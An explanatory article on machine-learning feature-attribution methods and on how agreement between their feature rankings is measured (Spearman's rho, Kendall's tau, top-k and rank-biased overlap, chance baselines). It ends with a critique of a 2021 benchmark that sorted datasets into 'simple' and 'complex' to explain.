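# Does agreement among feature-attribution methods show that a model is easy to explain?

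## What attribution methods do, and what their agreement is said to show

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining machine-learning models. A model is a function fitted to data. It takes a row of input values, such as one employee's personnel records, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the employee will quit. Each input variable is a feature. An attribution method scores each feature by how much it matters to the model, and sorting the scores ranks the features. Analysts use these rankings mostly for models too large to read directly, such as neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees. Two methods applied to the same model often produce different rankings.

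In *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, Wang, Mao and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees to model staff turnover, using a public dataset of 1,470 employees. They ranked the 52 features with permutation importance and SHAP, two methods defined below, and the rankings differed. Permutation importance put overtime first, satisfaction with the work environment second and stock options third. SHAP, in one of its two settings for tree models, put monthly income first, age second and overtime sixth. Only four features appear in both top tens, and monthly income is not in permutation importance's top ten.

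A manager who wants to know why people leave could interpret the difference between the rankings in three ways. One ranking may be wrong. Wang and colleagues reasoned this way when they took the permutation ranking as the ground truth and preferred whichever SHAP setting came closer to it. Both rankings may also be right but measure different things. Or perhaps the model is hard to explain, and a simpler one would have given matching lists. Some researchers hold this last view and its converse, that matching lists show a model to be easy to explain.

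### Local and global attribution

A local attribution explains a single prediction, such as one about an employee, a loan applicant or a sentence. For a model with $d$ features, it is a list of $d$ numbers, one per feature. A global attribution also has one number per feature, but it describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The lists in the turnover example are global, so each number covers all employees.

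Some methods produce global scores directly. Others produce local ones, which analysts then combine, usually by averaging their sizes. With $\varphi_{ij}$ for the local score of feature $j$ in the $i$-th of $m$ cases, *$\phi$-Table* (2025) gives the usual formula for SHAP:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\varphi_{ij}|$$

Taking the absolute value keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. It also removes their direction, so a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half can still rank highest.

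### The methods

A small invented model helps show how the methods differ. It predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, as 200 plus 10 for each square metre plus 100 for each room. It predicts 1,200 for a flat of 70 square metres with three rooms, and 1,100 for the average flat in the data, which has 60 square metres and three rooms.

SHAP takes a model, one input and a background sample of data, and returns one signed number per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The calculation starts from the average prediction, with no feature known, then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change it brings. Because that change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders:

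$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$ in a random order. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, each score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the rent example, area gets 10 × (70 − 60) = 100 euros. The number of rooms gets zero because three rooms is average.

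Permutation importance takes a fitted model, a table of data with the true answers, and a measure of performance. The procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the manual of a widely used software library, first computes the model's score $s$ on the intact table. It then shuffles the column of feature $j$ at random, computes the score again, and repeats the shuffle $K$ times:

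$$i_j = s-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,j}$$

Permutation importance gives one global number per feature, the average loss of performance when that feature's values are shuffled. Computing it requires the true answers, which SHAP does not use. For this reason, mlr3book's *Model Interpretation*, a textbook chapter, separates performance-based methods from prediction-based ones. The scikit-learn manual warns that the number describes how much this particular model relies on the feature, and that a feature a bad model barely uses may matter a great deal to a good one.

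Drop-column importance, also called LOCO (leave one covariate out) or LOFO (leave one feature out), measures how much performance falls when a new model is trained without a feature. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) defines it as the change in predictive performance from excluding the feature from the learning procedure. The method requires the training procedure as well as the data, and one more round of training for each feature. Retraining also lets the new model compensate for the missing feature with the remaining ones, which the original model can't do when a column is only shuffled.

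Given a model and one input, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates altered copies of the input, such as a sentence with some words left out, and collects the model's predictions for them. It then fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the small model are the local scores. The user must choose how to alter the input, how fast the weights fall with distance, and how strongly to penalise a complicated fit.

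Gradient methods also explain one input at a time, and they require a model with derivatives, such as a neural network. The plain gradient scores each feature by the rate at which the output changes when the feature moves slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's current value. Integrated gradients adds up the rate along a straight line from a chosen reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

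$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so they depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets a score of one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

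For the rent formula, the plain gradient is 10 for area and 100 for rooms, so it ranks rooms first. Gradient times input gives 700 for area and 300 for rooms, so it ranks area first. Integrated gradients, with the average flat as its baseline, gives 100 for area and 0 for rooms, the same as the SHAP scores. Each result is correct by its method's definition.

### Three claims about agreement

Comparing rankings is common in applied work, and researchers usually report the result as Spearman's rho, which measures how similar two rankings are on a scale from −1 to 1. Hriez (2026), in *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting*, compares four attribution methods on a model that forecasts temperatures in data centres, and argues that agreement among them increases confidence in the explanations. Ay Gul (2026), in *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification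 using tree-based models*, treats the rank correlation between SHAP and LIME as quantitative support for the explanations of a model that infers where a person is looking. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* (2026) checks a SHAP ranking against permutation importance, on the grounds that SHAP scores are unstable when features correlate.

Writers can use such comparisons to support three claims: that the model is easy to explain, that the explanation is correct, and that people can trust the model. They easily shift from one claim to another. Hriez, for example, expresses confidence in the explanations, but also takes the analysis to confirm that the model has captured meaningful thermal dependencies, which is a claim about the model.

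The idea that agreement marks a model as easy to explain comes from thinking about simple models. If each feature has its own separate effect and one effect is much larger than the others, any sensible method should find the large one, and the rankings should match. If many features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another, a method has to divide joint effects among features, and there is more than one defensible way to do it. Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?*, explicitly interpret high correlations between rankings as a sign of simple explanations and low ones as a sign of complex explanations. But even if simple models produce matching rankings, it doesn't follow that matching rankings indicate a simple model, because rankings might match for some other reason.

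The reverse claim is that the lower the correlation between methods, the harder the model is to explain. This assumes that the methods measure the same quantity. In the rent example, the plain gradient and SHAP rank the two features in opposite orders, although few models are easier to explain. The gradient measures the effect of adding one unit to a feature, while SHAP measures the effect of this flat's difference from the average.

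The claim that agreement shows an explanation to be correct has more precedent in science. Scientists often trust a result more when several methods with different weaknesses produce it; the biologist Richard Levins wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) applies this reasoning to attribution. SHAP, LIME and saliency maps (pictures that highlight the influential parts of an image) are prone to different errors, so a result they share is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

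Schuster and Boge set three conditions for treating agreement as evidence that an explanation is correct. The methods must share an explanatory goal, which rules out comparing a global SHAP explanation with a local LIME one. They must give different explanations for models that differ, because otherwise their agreement may have nothing to do with the model. And each method must give similar explanations for similar cases. Schuster and Boge accept that even then every method may give the same wrong answer, and they leave the question of how closely agreement correlates with correctness to future experiments. Each pair of methods also needs to be checked for whether their errors are independent. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression, with one particular choice of weights and no penalty for complexity, returns the Shapley values, so SHAP and LIME are closely related.

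Trust in the model is a further step. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) states the intuition that only trust in the explanation can build trust in the model. Contradictory explanations do make a prediction harder to rely on. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, one of whom described two explanations of the same refused loan. A past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not given the second, because the content of the first fitted what they knew about lending and that of the second contradicted it.

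When attribution methods agree on an explanation that exposes a flaw in a model, their agreement should lower trust in that model. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) describe, in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If every method attributed the classifier's predictions to the snow, the explanation would be correct, but the classifier would still fail on huskies photographed in snow. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) observe in *XALIGN* that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model.

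### Three senses of "easy to explain"

"Easy to explain" can mean that a feature ranking is easy to produce, that the ranking describes the model well, or that a person can understand the model.

How easy an attribution is to produce depends on how much computation it takes. Exact Shapley values require the value of every subset of features, $2^d$ in all for $d$ features, which is about a billion for thirty features. For ensembles of decision trees, however, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to find exact values in a time that grows only moderately with their size. An analyst can therefore quickly rank the features of a thousand-tree ensemble that nobody could read through, but has to settle for an estimate from samples for a small neural network with thirty inputs.

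A ranking is faithful if it describes the model well. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires that an explanation accurately reflect the model's behaviour, and points out that existing tests of this can give opposite results for the same explanation. Methods can also agree perfectly on scores that leave out an important fact about the model, such as whether its features interact. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, SHAP and integrated gradients both give each feature one half. They give the same scores for the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$, although each feature contributes separately to the average and neither affects the product while the other is zero. The two models therefore can't be told apart from the scores or from the methods' agreement.

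Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. They distinguish it from attribution, which only divides up a prediction. By that standard, the rent formula needs no attribution method, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Guidotti and colleagues write that researchers generally accept decision trees, rules and linear models as understandable, and usually judge how understandable they are by size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. They add that it also depends on the reader's expertise and available time. A loan officer with a free afternoon may be able to follow a set of rules that an applicant at the counter could not.

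## How the similarity of two rankings is measured

To calculate Spearman's rho for two attribution methods, an analyst first sorts the features by the absolute size of each method's scores, so that the most important feature gets rank 1. With $D_j$ for the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$, and $d$ features in all,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{d} D_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. Because the formula squares the differences, a feature that moves four places adds as much to the sum as sixteen features that each move one place. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this formula to absolute scores. Dropping the signs can change the ranking. Scores of +5, −4 and +1 rank in that order by absolute value, but −4 comes last if the signs are kept.

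Suppose the rent model of the previous section had six features, and three methods ranked them as follows.

| Feature | Reference ranking | Tail-changed ranking | Top-changed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rooms | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance to centre | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Age of building | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Floor | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Balcony | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The tail-changed ranking differs from the reference only in the three least important features. Its squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, so rho is 1 − (6 × 6)/(6 × 35) = 0.83. The top-changed ranking has the same squared differences and the same rho, but it makes the number of rooms the most important feature and moves area down to third. Someone who only wants to know what drives the rent most would therefore get a different answer from the top-changed ranking than from the reference.

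### Ties, and the order of averaging

The formula above is a shortcut. By definition, Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation, the ordinary measure of linear association, between the two lists of ranks $R$ and $S$:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)(S_j-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)^2\,\sum_j (S_j-\bar S)^2}}$$

According to MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient*, the two formulas give the same result if no features tie. With ties, only the longer one is valid. Tied features normally share the average of the places they occupy, so scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 get the ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) follow this convention in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, leave tied features in whatever order the sorting routine returns. This can create false agreement.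 If the software keeps ties in the order of the data columns, all the features that both methods score as zero will appear in the same order in both rankings.

For local attributions, the analyst must also decide whether to average before or after comparing the rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares methods that score training examples instead of features, computes each measure for every test case and then averages the results. The analyst can instead average each method's scores over all cases and compare the two global rankings. These approaches can give opposite results. Suppose one method gives three features the scores (9, 4, 1) for one flat and (1, 2, 3) for another, and a second method gives the same two lists the other way round. The rankings are reversed for each flat, so the average rho is −1. Both methods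 have the same global scores, (5, 3, 2), so the global rho is 1.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of features and asks whether both methods put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $Q$ in opposite orders,

$$\tau=\frac{C-Q}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Six features form 15 pairs. The tail-changed ranking reverses two of them, age against floor and age against balcony, so tau is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. The top-changed ranking also reverses two pairs, so its tau is also 0.73.

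Rankings that score the same on either tau or rho can still score differently on the other. If a method swapped the features in each neighbouring pair, giving the ranks 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, the squared differences would again add up to 6 and rho would be 0.83. But three pairs would be in the wrong order, and tau would fall to 0.60.

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which is 13/15, or 0.87, for both altered rankings. Without ties, it carries the same information as tau, since $\tau$ is twice the share minus 1. An analyst can restrict it to a few features of interest, for instance to check whether two methods both rank salary above credit score.

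### Looking only at the top

Readers of an explanation usually look at the first few features. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about this and defined four measures for the $k$ highest-ranked features. For methods $a$ and $b$, let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of top $k$ features, $R_a(j)$ and $R_b(j)$ the ranks of feature $j$, and $s_a(j)$ and $s_b(j)$ the signs of its scores.

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

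$$\text{rank agreement}=\frac{|\{j\in T_a\cap T_b: R_a(j)=R_b(j)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement}=\frac{|\{j\in T_a\cap T_b: s_a(j)=s_b(j)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{signed rank agreement}=\frac{|\{j\in T_a\cap T_b: R_a(j)=R_b(j),\ s_a(j)=s_b(j)\}|}{k}$$

Feature agreement is called top-k agreement elsewhere in this text. Suppose that in the example, distance lowers the rent in the reference explanation but raises it in the other two, and all other signs match. At $k=3$, sign agreement is 2/3 for both altered rankings. Signed rank agreement is 2/3 for the tail-changed ranking and 0 for the top-changed one, because none of the top three features keeps its place in the latter.

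Rank agreement gives no more credit to a feature that moves by one place than to one that drops out of the top $k$. Weighted rank agreement gives partial credit. Each shared feature contributes $1-|R_a(j)-R_b(j)|/k$, and the total is divided by $k$. Top-k rank correlation applies Spearman's rho only to features that at least one method places in its top $k$.

Several other measures also give more weight to the top of a ranking. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either top $k$. It falls faster than feature agreement. When one of the top three features changes, feature agreement is 2/3 and Jaccard similarity is 2/4. Average overlap averages the feature agreement at depths 1, 2 and so on up to $k$. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) adopts measures of this kind because Kendall's and Spearman's treat the top and bottom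 of a ranking alike. The paper also describes a weighted form of Kendall's measure in which a swap at rank $k$ has a penalty of $1/k$.

Rank-biased overlap uses every depth but gives the first ones more weight. With $A_\ell$ for the feature agreement at depth $\ell$, Hwang and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\,\ell-1}A_\ell+p^{\,d},\qquad p=1-\frac{1}{d}$$

The following table compares each altered ranking with the reference.

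| Measure | Tail-changed ranking | Top-changed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Feature agreement, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Feature agreement, k = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature agreement, k = 5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Rank agreement, k = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted rank agreement, k = 3 | 1 | 0.56 |
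| Top-k rank correlation, k = 3 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Average overlap, k = 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The choice of $k$ alone can determine which altered ranking looks closer to the reference. The tail-changed ranking looks closer at $k=1$ and $k=2$. The two tie at $k=3, because the top-changed ranking only reorders the first three features among themselves, and the top-changed ranking looks closer at $k=5$. An analyst who picks $k$ after seeing the results can therefore choose which ranking appears more similar to the reference.

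Feature agreement always reaches 1 when $k=d$, since both sets then contain every feature. It is also high well before that point. Two sets of five features drawn from seven must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6.

For rankings of training documents, *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) also uses an asymmetric version, which checks whether one method's top $m$ documents are in the other's larger top $M$. Applied to features, it would distinguish a method that ranks another method's top feature sixth from one that ranks it sixtieth.

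### What chance produces

A correlation means little unless we know what unrelated rankings would score. If one ranking is fixed and every order of the other is equally likely, the expected squared difference between a feature's two ranks averages $(d^2-1)/6$ over all features, so the expected sum is $d(d^2-1)/6$. Putting this sum into Spearman's formula gives a mean rho of 1 − 1 = 0.

For the spread, UCLA's *Distribution of Spearman's Rho*, an online calculator, gives the variance of the summed squared differences as $d^2(d+1)^2(d-1)/36$. Rho multiplies that sum by $6/(d(d^2-1))$, so the variance is multiplied by the square of this factor:

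$$\text{Var}(\rho)=\frac{36}{d^2(d^2-1)^2}\cdot\frac{d^2(d+1)^2(d-1)}{36}=\frac{1}{d-1}$$

The standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{d-1}$. For 4 features it is about 0.58, and for 72 features about 0.12.

Four features can be ranked in 24 orders, and only one matches a given ranking perfectly. WPI's *Probabilities of the Spearman Correlation* therefore lists the chance of a rho of 1 as 0.042. A two-sided test also counts the perfect reversal, which raises the probability to 2/24, or 0.083, so even a perfect match is not significant at the 5% level. The next table shows how the rho needed for significance falls as features are added. The thresholds up to 16 features come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, and the last is a normal approximation.

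| Features | Standard deviation of rho under chance | Rho needed for two-sided 5% significance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | not attainable |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 72 | 0.12 | about 0.23 |

The 0.83 in the rent example falls just short. Of the 720 possible orders of six features, 21 match the reference at least that well, so the two-sided probability is 42/720, or 0.058.

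Labels such as "weak" and "strong" are usually tied to fixed values of rho, so their meaning depends on the number of features. Two random rankings of four features have a rho of 0.5 or more in 5 of 24 cases. With 72 features, 0.5 is more than four standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one random pair in ten thousand would reach it. Krishna and colleagues count a rho below 0.50 as a non-trivial disagreement, and apply this cut-off to datasets of 7 and 20 features. For random rankings, 0.5 is 1.2 standard deviations above zero with 7 features and 2.2 with 20. Published scales also define the labels differently. A correlation of 0.7 counts as strong on one scale, but another, written for hydrology, requires at least 0.85.

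Cut-offs for rho don't carry over to the other measures either. For random rankings, Kendall's tau also averages zero but varies less than rho, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for six features and 0.08 for 72. Pairwise rank agreement averages one half, feature agreement $k/d$, and rank agreement $1/d$. Krishna and colleagues use a cut-off of 75% for the top five of seven features. In that setting, random rankings have an average feature agreement of 0.71 and pass the cut-off 11 times in 21, while their rank agreement averages 0.14. Feature agreement would therefore be much higher than rank agreement even if the methods' rankings were unrelated.

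In the staff-turnover example, permutation importance and SHAP shared four of their top ten features out of 52, a feature agreement of 0.4. Random pairs of rankings would average 0.19, and about one pair in twelve would share four or more of their top ten. This overlap alone is therefore poor evidence that the two methods found the same thing.

Two rankings can also have a significant rho and still disagree a great deal. With 72 features, a rho of 0.3 is easily significant at the 5% level, yet two such rankings would typically put about four in ten pairs of features in opposite orders. A significant result is evidence only that the rankings are related, and few people would expect two methods applied to the same model to produce unrelated rankings.

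Hwang and colleagues therefore use a more demanding reference for comparing repeated runs of SHAP. They generate random variations of one central ranking, where each reversed pair of features multiplies a variation's probability by a constant $q$. The reference is the average distance between two such variations. They chose values of $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5 to match the observed variability, and they present the result as an aid to interpretation, not as a significance test. This comparison is more useful than the standard test, though its result depends on $q$.

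The standard test also assumes that all orders are equally likely, which may be false when neighbouring features get similar scores. MathWorld reports a 2026 theorem by Xie and Zhu on pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The variance of rho stays near 0.222 as the walks get longer, instead of shrinking to zero, so the standard test almost always finds a relation between long independent walks. Attribution scores for adjacent pixels or successive hours may have some of this smoothness. If they do, $1/\sqrt{d-1}$ understates how much rho varies by chance.

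### Near-zero scores

Many models have a long list of inputs and rely on only a few. Take a model with twenty features that uses three of them, and two methods that both rank those three correctly. Each method gives the other seventeen features tiny scores that differ only through sampling noise, so their order is random. The top three add nothing to the sum of squared differences, and the remaining seventeen add 17 × 288/6 = 816 on average. Rho then averages

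$$1-\frac{6\times 816}{20\times 399}=0.39$$

The two methods agree on everything the model does, but a reader who saw only the correlation would conclude that they largely disagree. If the model had 72 features and still used three, the average correlation would be 0.12, at most one standard deviation above zero.

If both methods give the seventeen unused features exactly zero, all seventeen tie at rank 12 and rho is 1. If one method gives them exact zeros and the other gives them noise, rho is 0.62. The shortcut formula would give 0.69, but it is not valid when there are ties. Rounding the scores before ranking them can raise rho from 0.39 to 1 without changing the explanations in a way that a user would notice.

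*AGOP-IxG* (2026) proposes an attribution method and tests it on constructed data where some features are pure noise and have a true importance of zero. On the linear task, the new method has a Spearman's rho of 0.707 and LIME has 0.696, but the difference is smaller than the reported spread of either figure, so it hardly establishes a winner. LIME leads on top-k agreement with the ground truth, at 0.915. Noise in the tail of the ranking may help explain why the same LIME explanations score lower on rho than on top-k agreement. When the true ranking contains many tied zeros, a method that gives every noise feature a slightly different score can't reach a rho of 1, even if it puts all the real features in the right order.

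Long rankings can also hide disagreement. If two methods ranked 72 features identically except that one reversed the order of the top ten, Spearman's rho would still be 0.995, because the reversal moves each of those features by at most nine places out of a possible 71. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* rejects rho partly because large differences among the bottom ranks dominate the result.

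### Correlating the scores instead of the ranks

Pearson correlation can be applied to the scores themselves rather than to their ranks, so tiny scores have little influence. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue for this in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* with an invented example, the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two methods give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is −0.43 and Spearman's rho is −0.25, but the Pearson correlation is 0.99. Most readers would say the two explanations agree, since both attribute the positive verdict to "great".

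The same property can make Pearson correlation too high. If two methods give four features the scores (100, 3, 2, 1) and (100, 1, 2, 3), their Pearson correlation is 0.999, and it would be nearly as high for almost any small scores for the last three features. That is acceptable if only the leading feature matters. But a loan applicant who can't change the leading feature, such as age, needs to know which feature comes second, and the two methods disagree about that. Pearson correlation also depends on the size of the scores, and nearly all the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

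Spearman and Pearson correlations can also differ because of signs. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two explanations with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. They rank features by absolute size, so a feature can keep its rank while its effect changes from positive to negative. They also show a pair with a Pearson correlation of 1 but clearly different ranks, which happens when scores are so close that a negligible change reorders them.

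Whether such reordering matters depends on how people use the explanation. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models with different background samples, then compared the runs by the straight-line distance between the lists of scores and by the overlap of the top three features. On a credit dataset with ten features, the share of comparisons in which the distance exceeded its random baseline rounded to zero. For the top three features, between 10% and 65% of comparisons exceeded the baseline, depending on the model and sampling method. The scores barely changed, but a customer who was told the three main reasons for being refused credit could have received a different list from each run.

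### More than two methods

Studies that compare several methods often report the average rho over all pairs. This average is closely related to Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among $m$ rankings that runs from 0 to 1. To compute W, add up the ranks that each feature receives from all the methods. If the methods agree, the totals differ widely, because some features always get low numbers and others always get high ones. If they don't, the totals are all similar. With $T_j$ for the total of feature $j$, $\bar T$ for the average total and $\bar\rho$ for the average pairwise rho, and assuming no ties,

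$$W=\frac{12\sum_j (T_j-\bar T)^2}{m^2\,d(d^2-1)}=\frac{1+(m-1)\bar\rho}{m}$$

In the rent example, the features' ranks across the three rankings add up to 5, 5, 8, 14, 14 and 17, which gives a W of 0.85. Rho is 0.83 between the reference and each altered ranking and 0.66 between the two altered rankings. The average of these three values is 0.77, which gives the same W.

W looks higher than the average rho because random rankings have an average rho of 0 but a W of $1/m$, which is one half for two methods and one third for three. Two methods with a W of 0.5 therefore agree no better than chance. The average rho can't go below $-1/(m-1)$, since three or more rankings can't all be the reverse of one another.

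Neither number shows how agreement is distributed among the methods. If two methods give identical rankings and a third is unrelated to both, the pairwise correlations are 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.33 and a W of 0.56. Three methods that all correlate at 0.33 with one another give the same figures. Adding a near-copy of a method already in the comparison can also raise the average without adding information about the model. Two unrelated methods have an average rho of 0, and including a second version of one of them raises it to 0.33.

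## The benchmark that sorted models into simple and complex to explain

In 2021, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a benchmark to test whether six explanation tools rank a model's features alike, and whether that agreement depends on the dataset the model learned from. They concluded that it does, and used the results to publish one list of datasets that lead to simple explanations and another of datasets that lead to complex ones. A year later, the same team's follow-up study placed most of the "simple" datasets among the hardest to explain.

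### From 41 datasets to 492 rankings

Ribeiro and colleagues chose 41 of the most used datasets on OpenML, a public platform for sharing machine-learning data. Each dataset had two classes to predict, such as spam and ordinary email, and no missing values. They converted categories to numbers and rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1.

A clustering algorithm called k-means grouped the datasets by 15 properties that OpenML publishes for each one. These include the number of features, the number of rows, the percentages of numeric, symbolic and binary features, and the percentage of rows in the larger class. K-means places $k$ centres, assigns each dataset to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its datasets, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

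The analyst has to choose $k$. Ribeiro and colleagues tried every value from 2 to 20 and compared silhouette scores. If $a$ is a dataset's average distance to the other members of its group, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group, its silhouette is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A silhouette score near 1 means that the dataset clearly belongs to its group, and a score near 0 means that it lies on the border between two groups. Ribeiro and colleagues settled on three groups, with an average silhouette of 0.28. By a common rule of thumb, an average between 0.26 and 0.50 is a sign of weak structure that may be an artefact. The groups had 21, 17 and 3 datasets, and Ribeiro and colleagues dropped the one with 3 because it was too small.

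Several of the 15 properties measure nearly the same thing. With two classes, the percentages of rows in the larger and smaller class add up to 100, and either one determines class entropy, which measures how evenly the rows are divided. Class balance therefore counts three times in the distances between datasets. None of the properties measures whether features interact or how strongly they correlate with one another.

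Ribeiro and colleagues then coded each property as above or below average and drew a map that places datasets near the codes they tend to have. They inspected the map and described the group of 21 as having many features, many rows, mostly numeric features and one dominant class, and the group of 17 as having the reverse profile. They concluded that the group of 21 was more complex.

The benchmark included two models trained on each dataset, 82 in all. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the data. The other used gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Six tools then ranked the features of every model.

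| Tool | What its score for a feature measures | Uses the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| CIU | How far the output can move as the feature varies | No |
| Dalex | Loss of performance after altering the feature's values | Yes |
| Eli5 | Loss of performance when the test data lack the feature | Yes |
| Lofo | Loss of performance after retraining without the feature | Yes |
| SHAP | Average contribution to predictions over all orders of adding features | No |
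| Skater | Change in the entropy of predictions after disturbing the feature | No |

Applying six tools to 82 models produces 492 rankings. The body of the paper gives this number, but the abstract gives 592. The six tools form 15 pairs, so each model has 15 values of Spearman's rho.

### From low correlations to "complex" explanations

In the group of 21 datasets, most pairs of tools had low or negligible correlations for both kinds of model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a boosted model of breast-cancer data (the wdbc dataset), where most of the 15 correlations were close to zero. In the group of 17, many correlations were high, but they varied widely between datasets, and some were strongly negative.

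Their explanation is that a dataset of low complexity allows only a few rankings of the features, perhaps only one, so the tools have to agree, while a dataset of high complexity allows many, so the tools diverge. They call the models trained on the 17 datasets "ensemble-tree models with simple explainabilities" and those trained on the 21 "ensemble-tree models with complex explainabilities". They limit the terms to tree ensembles until someone tests other algorithms.

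The scatter in the "simple" group fits poorly with this account. If each of these models had only one reasonable feature ranking, the tools should rarely disagree about it and almost never rank the features in opposite orders.

### The sequel

Ribeiro Filho, Cardoso and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Based on Item Response Theory (eXirt)*, used the same 41 datasets to introduce an attribution method of their own. The method, eXirt, borrows from the statistics of examinations. Item response theory estimates a candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and allows for the fact that questions differ. The probability that candidate $j$, with ability $\theta_j$, answers question $i$ correctly is

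$$P_{ij}=c_i+\frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

where $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ measures how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and $c_i$ is the chance of guessing the answer. In eXirt, the rows of the test data are the questions. The candidates are the original model and copies of it that receive disturbed data. The method disturbs one feature at a time in seven ways, such as setting all its values to zero or reversing their order. If disturbing a feature lowers the estimated ability a lot, that feature ranks high.

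With $d$ features, eXirt has $7d+1$ candidates. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues write that item response theory gives accurate results with more than 100 candidates. A dataset needs at least 15 features to exceed that number, and a dataset with three features gives 22 candidates.

They trained four kinds of tree ensemble on each dataset, for a total of 164 models. They ranked each model's features with eXirt and the six older tools, which gave 1,148 rankings. They also repeated the clustering, and this time the best number of groups was four, with an average silhouette of 0.353, still weak by the rule of thumb.

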